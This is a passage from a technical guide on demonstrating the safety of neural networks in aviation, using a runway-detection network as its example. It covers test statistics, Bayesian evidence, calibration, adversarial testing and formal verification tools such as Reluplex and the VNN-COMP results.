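The National Academies want a separate verification team that sets its own data requirements. A separate data team would collect its images. For the runway network, the verifiers would choose their own airfields, flights and labellers without seeing the developers' list. This makes leakage less likely and can expose labelling mistakes that the developers' own test would miss because it shares them.

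The National Academies also suggest having several teams develop requirements independently, and regard good agreement among the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Suppose two teams each list 40 conditions that the images must include. If 36 appear on both lists, the teams have found 44 conditions in total and have probably missed few. If only 20 appear on both, they have found 60, but the formula ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping gives a total of 40 × 40 / 20 = 80, so about 20 conditions would be missing from both lists.

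This estimate assumes that the teams' omissions are unrelated. Two teams from a dry region might both forget standing water, and their lists would still agree. Agreement shows that the requirements do not depend on one team's peculiarities, but not that they are complete. It is stronger evidence of completeness when the teams have different backgrounds, for example when they include pilots from different climates.

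The verification images are useful only until the developers train on them. If the developers correct the network using images it failed on, the team needs new images for the next test.

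## Testing how often the network fails

The failure budget allows the runway network to cause wrong guidance on at most one landing in 1,000. To show that the network meets this limit, the applicant runs the frozen version on landings not used in its training and counts the failures. The reviewers must then judge whether there were enough landings and whether they resembled those that owners will fly.

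### How many landings are enough

A bad network can pass a short test by luck. Suppose a network fails on each landing with probability p, independently of the others. It completes n landings without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. If it fails on 1 landing in 500, twice the allowed rate, it still has a 98 per cent chance of completing ten landings without failing.

Testers commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of being fooled in this way. They therefore need enough landings that

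(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05,

which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so n is about 3/p. The table applies this rule to three failure rates from the runway example, assuming six landings an hour.

| Allowed failure rate | Landings needed without a failure | Time for one aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the network, with the check working normally) | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
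| 1 in 100,000 (the network in fog that also weakens the check) | 300,000 | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (the network with no check) | 3,000,000 | 57 years |

The first test is feasible, but the second would take 5.7 years of continuous fog. If the allowed failure rate applies separately to each group of runways and each kind of weather, even the first test would need 30,000 landings for ten groups.

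When a network passes such a test, engineers say that it meets its limit with "95 per cent confidence". This means that a network worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The share of passing networks that meet the limit can still be lower than 95 per cent, and it is zero if a company submits only bad networks.

If the network fails once, the applicant needs more landings. The chance of at most one failure in n landings is

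(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1),

and for p = 1 in 1,000 this falls to 5 per cent at about 4,750 landings. The applicant should choose between the two plans before the test starts. An applicant who plans 3,000 landings, sees a failure and carries on to 4,750 has given the network two chances to pass. A network that fails exactly once per 1,000 landings would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

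The longer test is less likely to reject a good network. A network that fails once in 10,000 landings, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74 per cent chance of passing the 3,000-landing test and a 92 per cent chance of passing the longer one.

After a failure, developers will want to retrain the network, but the retrained version is a different network, so the test count starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about conventional programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A correction can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in the corrected program except by running it for a long time.

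### What counts as one trial

One landing without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. If the applicant counted each video frame as an independent trial, the same landing would seem to show a failure rate below 1 in 600, because a minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames.

The frames are not independent because they show the same runway through the same lens in the same light. A network that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too. The errors of Daedalean's second network typically stayed correlated for about three seconds, so the applicant might propose counting each three-second block as one trial. That would leave 20 trials, but they would still all come from one runway on one day.

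Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, face the same problem with a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. They count each decision by the monitor, rather than each sensor reading, as one trial. They acknowledge that successive decisions may still depend on one another, so independence is at best an approximation.

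Whole landings can depend on one another too. Suppose the applicant makes all 3,000 landings on ten runways. If failures depend mainly on the runway, the test amounts to ten trials, and a network that passes on all ten could still fail on a quarter of all runways.

The calculation can allow for such links. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses one unknown for the probability that a run fails and another for the probability that a run fails straight after a failed one. The assessor also states how likely it is that the runs are linked. This helps when failures come in streaks, but it does not reveal that all the landings used the same ten runways, so reviewers still need a list of the runways, dates, aircraft and pilots.

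### Making the test match real use

A network has no failure rate apart from the way people use it. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the error of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, as

the sum over all inputs x of (probability of x in use) × (1 if the network is wrong on x, 0 if it is right).

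They point out that this equals the *probability of failure on demand* in the safety standard IEC 61508. The first factor depends on the users. Suppose the runway network fails on 1 in 100 approaches towards a low sun and on 1 in 10,000 others. A pilot who faces a low sun on 1 per cent of approaches will see a failure about once in 5,000 approaches. A pilot who flies home to a west-facing runway after work, and faces a low sun on a quarter of approaches, will see a failure about once in 390.

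The test landings should therefore have the same mix of airfields, seasons and times of day as the owners' landings, and include some untidy approaches, since professional test pilots are likely to fly more accurately than many owners. The applicant has to record exactly which version, camera and computer it tested. Researchers have often neglected this. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 studies published between 2011 and 2018 and found none that focused on precisely defined test configurations.

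Counting failures also requires knowing the right answer. For the runway network, accurate satellite positioning can show where the aircraft was. A system whose output changes what happens next is harder to judge. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, so the result depends on the analysts' model.

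The same difficulty arises if the pilot follows the network's guidance, because the guidance then affects where the aircraft goes and what the camera captures. The applicant can avoid this by recording the guidance without displaying it. But such a test doesn't measure how pilots react to the display, so the applicant has to study that separately.

The records must also show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad compared detailed records with ones that show a failure occurred but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that the less detailed records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The runway network's records should separate wrong guidance from missing guidance, because the hazard analysis rates wrong guidance without a warning as more severe.

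Simulated landings cost much less than real ones. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but add that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and the method used to judge whether each result is correct. For example, if a simulator draws fog wrongly, running 300,000 simulated landings in fog instead of 3,000 does not make the evidence more convincing.

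### The limits for very low failure rates

The most critical aircraft software must fail so rarely that nobody can demonstrate its reliability by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that the average wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

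The strict requirement makes sense for a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a critical system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft may carry many critical systems, which would raise the overall risk.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a failure-free test implies about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

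t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When a program has run for some time without failing, an observer should expect only a 50 per cent chance that it will run as long again without failing. By this rule, after 3,000 landings without a failure, there is an even chance of another 3,000 without one and a 10 per cent chance of another 27,000. A few hundred owners could easily make 27,000 landings in a year. The applicant should therefore expect failures, though the independent check should catch most of them.

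The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet about 400 years, or 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could be enough to make the same comparison for injuries.

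Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since covered almost that distance. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, with 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about serious crashes in those places, but it does not complete the calculation about deaths, which applies to miles without a death in cars whose failure rate stays the same. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Most importantly for an authority, the taxis drove these miles in service, so the evidence was not available when somebody had to decide whether to allow the first ones on the road.

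Real vehicles and roads keep changing, so the assumption of a constant failure rate is normally wrong. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a specialist mailing list, accepts this but defends the calculation as a check on excessive claims, because evidence that would be too weak even under ideal conditions is certainly too weak under real ones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 similarly recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

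### Using evidence from before the test

An applicant usually knows something about a system before testing it. For example, engineers may have checked the code of a simple backup line by line. *Bayesian* methods combine such knowledge with the test results. Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the *prior*, and the assessor updates them after the test.

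Few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate, yet when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on these guesses. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a level of confidence, such as 90 per cent, that the failure rate is no higher than some goal. The method then uses the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favourable conclusion.

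Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, prove that the least favourable prior contains only two possible failure rates. When the test has no failures, one of them is exactly the goal, ε, the worst rate that still counts as meeting it. The other is just above p, the limit that the applicant wants to demonstrate, because a network only slightly worse than the limit is the hardest bad network to detect. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, then after n trials without a failure the confidence that the limit holds is at least

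θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the 275 million miles. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that they are at least as safe as humans. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, it takes 476 million.

For the runway network, suppose the goal is 1 failure in 100,000 landings, and the limit is still 1 in 1,000. The formula gives these numbers of failure-free landings for 95 per cent confidence in the limit:

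| Prior confidence that the network meets the goal | Landings needed |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 755 |
| 50 per cent | 2,970 |
| 10 per cent | 5,190 |

A strong prior thus cuts the number of landings needed by about three quarters, which gives the applicant a reason to exaggerate it. Reviewers should ask where the 90 per cent comes from. It could come from the developers' record. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed in n projects out of n should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90 per cent, the developers would need eight earlier networks that all met the goal of 1 in 100,000. Somebody would need to have shown that each of the eight met it, which would take about 300,000 landings per network if they relied on testing. The new network would also have to be similar to the old ones.

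A strong prior is easier to justify for a simple backup than for a neural network. Engineers sometimes argue that a small conventional program may contain no faults, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this argument can work for machine learning, because failures are too easy to find.

The method makes other assumptions that reviewers can check. The trials must be independent and the failure rate constant, as in the simpler calculation. The evidence behind the prior must also be separate from the test, or the applicant would count the same evidence twice. Because the assessor has said nothing about failure rates below the goal, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal.

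### Estimates for each situation

A test can include many trials overall but hardly any in the conditions that matter most. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show this in *CUBICS* with YOLOv12, a network that finds objects in images. They trained it on a large set of American driving scenes and counted how many of the labelled people it found in each kind of weather and light.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
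|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65 per cent |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65 per cent |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58 per cent |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25 per cent |

The overall figure doesn't indicate how often the network fails in fog at dawn, even though it looks precise because it comes from almost 25,000 people. The estimate for fog is very uncertain because it comes from only 22 people, some of whom may have appeared in the same image. Many of the missed people were probably small or distant, so the figures don't measure how often a car would fail to notice someone in its path.

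To avoid extreme conclusions from little data, Herd and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation, so 5 out of 22 becomes 6 out of 24, or 25 per cent. In one situation, fog at night, the test images contained a single truck, which the network missed. The method estimates that the network would find a third of such trucks, instead of none, and gives this estimate a high uncertainty.

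The same arithmetic works when a test produces no failures. If the runway network has made 20 landings in haze without a failure, its estimated failure rate is 1 in 22, or 45 times the budget. The applicant therefore has too little evidence to include haze in the operating conditions, though this doesn't show that the network is bad.

Separate estimates for each condition work only if the testers classify the conditions correctly. When the researchers deliberately moved some results from clear days into fog at dawn, the network appeared to do better in fog. Even a small share of misclassified results had a visible effect, because there were so few genuine results from fog at dawn.

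The number of situations also grows quickly. If the applicant listed five factors with four values each for its data, there would be 1,024 combinations, and testing 3,000 landings for each would take about 3 million landings. The applicant therefore has to group situations, and the reviewers have to judge whether any group combines situations that differ in important ways. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a group, for instance among people in dark clothes at night.

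Herd and colleagues cite Popov's *Dynamic safety assessment of autonomous vehicle based on multivariate Bayesian inference* (2025) as an example of work that lets failure rates depend on the surroundings. The National Academies want testers to measure the system's error rates in every scenario, including its error rates in detecting unfamiliar inputs and departures from its operating conditions.

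### Searching for the worst cases

Testers can search for dangerous landings instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. In a simulator, a program might vary the sun's height, the aircraft's position and the wear on the paint to search for the combination that produces the largest error. After a thousand attempts, it might find that the guidance is one degree wrong when the sun is 7 degrees high and the aircraft is far to the left.

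Such a search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. The developers could estimate that from how often pilots meet those conditions. A related method, *importance sampling*, can save many trials by testing rare and dangerous conditions more often than they occur in practice. The testers then weight the results to match real frequencies, as they would for a dataset with too many wet landings.

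Testers can also add increasing amounts of blur, rain or glare to real images and record the amount at which the guidance first goes wrong. The network needs more work if it fails at a level of blur that the camera produces in ordinary turbulence. If it fails only on images in which a person could not find the runway either, the operating conditions probably exclude such images already.

An *adversarial* test changes the network's input in ways calculated to cause a mistake. The changes may be too slight for a person to notice, though researchers have also fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers. RobustBench, a public benchmark, measures how often image classifiers still give the right answer under such attacks. The National Academies reported in 2025 that even the best classifiers on the benchmark were right not much more than 70 per cent of the time.

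The failure rate from an adversarial test should not go into the failure budget. The test deliberately changes the pixels that will do the most damage, which weather does not do, so a network that does badly in it may still do well on ordinary landings. The rate matters if somebody could gain from misleading the aircraft. It is also a reason not to assume that the network will get an image right because it looks almost the same as a tested one. Passing an adversarial test is weaker evidence than failing one, since a better attack might succeed.

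### Whether the network's confidence is justified

Many networks give a confidence figure with each answer. The runway system could use that figure to withdraw guidance when it is low, but only if the figure is accurate. A network is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its confidence figures imply. For example, 99 per cent of the answers it gives with 99 per cent confidence should be right.

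Reviewers should ask for calibration results in each situation, because overconfidence in one can cancel out underconfidence in another. Suppose the network reports 99 per cent confidence for 10,000 images. It makes 18 mistakes in the 9,000 clear images and 82 in the 1,000 hazy ones. The total of 100 mistakes matches the reported confidence, but the error rate in haze is 8.2 per cent, about eight times the 1 per cent that the confidence implies. A system that used the reported confidence to decide when to display guidance would keep displaying it in haze.

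According to the National Academies, developers need comparatively little data to calibrate a network, but those data should be as close as possible to what the network will process in use. Calibration does not make a network accurate. A perfectly calibrated network that assigns 90 per cent confidence to every image will still be wrong on about one in ten.

### Reliance on irrelevant cues

A network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. One network, for example, recognised bears by the snow behind them. Ordinary test images do not expose this problem if they contain the same accidental pattern as the training images. The National Academies suggest changing the background, or other details that should not matter, and checking whether the answer changes.

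For the runway network, a tester could take an image of a runway in a forest and replace the trees with desert. The runway's position has not changed, so the guidance should not change. The tester could also erase the runway and leave the forest. If the network still detects a runway, it must be using something else in the scene, perhaps the gap in the trees or a nearby car park.

Edited images can mislead testers, because the network may react to traces of the editing. A useful control is to cut out the runway and paste it back into its original background. If the guidance still changes, the editing caused the change.

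Another method is to map the parts of the image that most affected the answer. The National Academies consider such explanations important but say that they need improvement. In either case, somebody who knows about flying has to decide which cues are irrelevant. For instance, it is reasonable for the network to judge the aircraft's tilt from the horizon, even though the horizon is not part of the runway, but sheep on the grass beside the runway should not affect its answer.

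If developers find a bad cue, they can apply the same changes to the training images so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. They then have to retrain and retest the network. A network that passes every such test may still rely on a cue that nobody thought to change.

### When testing is enough

Testing alone can be enough when an occasional failure is tolerable and realistic trials are cheap. For example, if an authority accepted one bad recommendation in 100 flights from a network that suggests cruising levels, about 300 independent flights without a bad recommendation would be enough. Conditions would have to stay much the same, and someone would have to be able to tell bad recommendations from good ones.

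Fast tests can extend this to much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure in ten hours must not exceed 10⁻⁹, but which receives only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. They warn that few real-time systems are like this, and that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it. The runway network receives six images a second, and a realistic test covers a whole landing.

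There is no single failure rate at which testing stops being useful. Other writers have said that Littlewood and Strigini set this limit at 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In their 2011 article, they reply that they never set a limit, because it depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

An applicant could probably test the runway network on 3,000 landings in each main group of conditions, but not on the 300,000 in fog. To include fog, the applicant needs another kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set.

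The independent check reduces the number of landings needed, but the check needs testing too. It is allowed to miss at most 1 in 1,000 wrong outputs, so by the same rule it needs testing on about 3,000 of them. A network that just meets its budget produces about one wrong output per 1,000 landings, so collecting 3,000 would take 3 million landings, as many as testing the network without a check. The applicant can feed the check artificial errors instead, which takes far less time, but the result is valid only if they resemble the network's real errors.

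## Proving properties of the network mathematically

Testing can't establish how often the runway network fails in fog, because the applicant would need 300,000 foggy landings. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without any landings. Zhang and Li note that the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods for systems at high integrity levels.

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a stated set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of the statement to be proved:

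for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true.

Here f is the network, P describes the stated set of inputs, and Q describes the allowed outputs. A program called a *verifier* searches for a *counterexample*, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

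y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. An engineer could test every combination of inputs in steps of 0.1. All 121 tests would pass, but they would not cover the values in between.

*Bound propagation* covers those values by working with ranges. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second neuron, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it adds two maximums that can't occur together. The first neuron reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1.

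*Case splitting* recovers that fact. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron gives 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first neuron gives 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds.

One comparison was enough for both neurons here, but in general each neuron may need its own split into "zero" and "not zero". The number of cases can then double with each added neuron, as the number of combinations did in coverage testing.

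Verifiers can avoid most of these cases, for example by splitting the range of an input instead of a neuron. If x₁ is at most 0.5, the first neuron gives at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5, the two limits swap and y is still at most 1.5. These two cases are enough to prove the requirement. This works well for a network with a few inputs, but halving the range of every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image would produce 2^10,000 cases.

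A verifier can also keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its two end points. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel out, which proves the requirement without splitting into cases. In larger networks the lines usually give inexact bounds, so the best current tools calculate these bounds first and split into cases only where they are too loose.

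### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a new method to 300-neuron networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

The system's original design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft computers. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.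 The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear inequalities. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate unknowns and allows their values to violate the max rule temporarily. It then repairs the violations one at a time, splitting into cases only after it has repaired the same neuron five times. The researchers found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. They also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours. None of the five solved more than three problems, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

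The researchers then checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one. The table shows seven of them.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar to 1 | "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
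| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Undecided for 1 network | Not given |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

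The researchers checked each of the other three properties on one network, and all three held. The settled cases took about ten days of computing in total. The proofs were a large advance, but they concern single pieces of advice and do not show that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision.

### What current tools can prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools.

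The 2026 competition included the ten ACAS Xu properties, with the first four checked on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 cases. Each case had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled every case, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property, whereas a French tool called PyRAT proved it for every network in less than three seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample to property 7, which Reluplex could not decide. Newer computers account for some of the improvement.

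When developers retrain a network, they have to start counting test landings again from zero, but they could recheck all 186 of these cases in at most six hours.

The competition also included much larger networks. The table shows how many cases α,β-CROWN settled, by proof or counterexample.

| Network | What could vary | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Distance, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
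| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and other parameters | From one pixel to all pixels, within small limits | 18 of 18 |
| A simplified version of YOLO, which finds objects | All pixels, within small limits | 66 of 72 |
| Two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network | Every colour value, by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
| Six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier | Every colour value, by up to 8/255 of its range | 38 of 60 |

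The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but the transformers contain more complicated functions, and the organisers of the transformer test had removed the easy cases. The test of the six classifiers also includes many cases chosen for their difficulty.

Training a network to make proofs easier may also make it less accurate. One of the six classifiers sorts small photographs into ten categories. When its developers trained it to resist changes of 2/255, it classified 84 per cent of unaltered images correctly. For 66 per cent of all the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of that size would make it wrong. When the developers trained the same design to resist changes of 8/255, these figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. Training the runway network this way might let an applicant prove more about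 it, but the network might also misplace more runways.

### Whether to trust the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main competition. They recorded one from α,β-CROWN, on a set of problems with deliberately well-hidden counterexamples.

Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the input and looking at the output. In the vision transformer test, the tool ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The organisers gave it full marks because no other tool had produced a counterexample. But the people who set this test had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other tests,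 so a reviewer should be cautious about its perfect score.

Some tools also report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, self-described as "high-confidence but unsound", searches for the network's most extreme outputs and reports success if the ones it finds stay within the limits. For large networks, NNV and n2v can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An applicant should state which method produced each result.

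Cordeiro and colleagues describe a way to check a verifier's proofs. The verifier records its proof as a *proof certificate*, and a much simpler program checks every step, so reviewers need to trust only the checker. The verifier Marabou already produces certificates for several types of neuron. Other researchers have written a separate checker that uses exact arithmetic, though it is slower. The competition's organisers hope to require certificates eventually.

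Certificates would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 with no recorded incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. With a certificate, reviewers could accept a proof without first deciding how far to trust AI-written code.

### Choosing properties that matter

Someone who knows the application has to choose which properties to prove, because a verifier can prove a useless property as easily as a useful one. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software also wrote its properties. They knew that "clear of conflict" is dangerous advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, the engineers could describe that situation with five ranges of numbers, which other engineers could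 check.

Engineers can also use proofs to measure how well a network performs. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) requires a network to pitch a drone down whenever it is more than a certain distance above its intended path. The researchers look for the smallest distance at which the proof succeeds. A smaller distance means that the network follows the path more closely. Another property describes desirable behaviour that does not appear in the data, so somebody had to know that the drone should behave that way, and tests on held-out data would have missed it.

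Suppose the applicant used a second, small network to turn the positions of the runway's four corners into guidance. Its inputs would be eight coordinates, and a pilot could help write a property for them. For example, if the corner positions show that the aircraft is more than half a degree below the correct path, the display must never show "on path" or "too high". The hazard analysis is a reason to prove this property first, because an aircraft that is too low can hit the ground short of the runway.

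Sometimes a proof only needs to rule out the worst mistake. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, give the example of a network that predicts whether a driver's reactions will be slow, medium or fast. A verifier can prove that small changes to an input will not turn "fast" into "slow", even if they might turn it into "medium". But if a car uses the prediction to decide when to hand control back to the driver, somebody who understands the handover has to notice that mistaking a slow driver for a fast one is probably more dangerous.

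A property can be true for a trivial reason. If it applies only to aircraft that are both above 2,000 feet and below 1,000 feet, it holds for every network because no aircraft meets the condition. Mixing up feet and metres is harder to spot, since the verifier would check the wrong range of heights without reporting an error. Reviewers can look for such mistakes by asking for several recorded flights that meet the property's conditions.

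When a property fails, engineers have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. Katz and colleagues report an example of each. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but this was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 failed because of a fault in the network, whose advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers expected retraining to correct it.

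Applicants have an incentive to put every failure in the first group, so reviewers should ask for a written reason and a proof of the requirement that replaces the failed one.

Even well-chosen properties cover only part of what a network does, and proving them guarantees nothing about situations they don't cover. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* observes that formal methods have given strong guarantees for selected ACAS Xu properties, but that nobody has used them to show that a network matches the full policy for every entry in a table of situations.

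### Why images are harder

The obvious property to prove about the runway network is that it locates the runway's corners accurately in every picture of a runway taken within the operating conditions. But, as with Goodloe's hummingbird, "every picture of a runway" is hard to define using only the brightness of pixels. Writing that definition would require solving much of the problem the network is meant to solve.

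Researchers usually replace this definition with small regions around known images. They prove *local robustness*, which means that the network's answer stays the same, or nearly the same, when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. If each pixel in a 100-by-100 grey image can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are about 10^4,771 possible images, far more than anyone could test. But they all look like the original, so a proof about them doesn't cover the same runway in rain.

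Local robustness also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the network mistakenly places a corner on the taxiway in the original image, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake in all the others.

Ordinary camera movements can change an image much more than these proofs cover. One test in the 2026 competition concerned networks that recognise objects indoors while the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 cases, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A light aircraft on approach moves about 6.4 metres between images, or 640,000 times as far.

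Grese and Pasareanu describe a method that can cover larger regions than those around single data points. It groups similar data points that have the same label, and a verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout a region around each group's centre. The regions still depend on which examples the developers collected.

A more ambitious approach, already mentioned for weather, uses a second network to simulate the images. This *generator* draws a picture from a few meaningful numbers, and the verifier works with those numbers instead of thousands of pixels. In one competition test, a generator draws the view from a car, given the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The network being verified must estimate that distance to within a small margin. Of 21 cases, α,β-CROWN proved 8, refuted 12 and left one undecided.

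In another test, closer to the runway example, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images that a generator produces from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The property tested was that the network's output stays close to that of a simpler model, so the proofs do not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

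*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a similar method for steering. One of its requirements is that the network always predicts a right turn if the image indicates one. A person can read and question this requirement more easily than a list of pixel limits. But the proof does not cover wet roads if the generator never learned to draw them.

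The same problem affects a proof about fog. Engineers could model fog by blending each pixel with grey at a strength between 0 and 70 per cent. For a given clear image, only the strength would vary, so the proof might be easy. Real fog, though, is patchy and hides the far end of a runway more than the near end. The engineers could add variables for distance and patchiness, but they would still need to test the model by comparing it with photographs of real fog.

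Proofs can still be useful for a landing system. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for automatic landing, mentions work by Kouvaros and colleagues, who obtained robustness guarantees for networks that locate key points in an image to estimate an aircraft's position. Such a guarantee could show that a small amount of camera noise will not move the detected corners of the runway far, though it does not cover weather.

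### The proved network and the installed one

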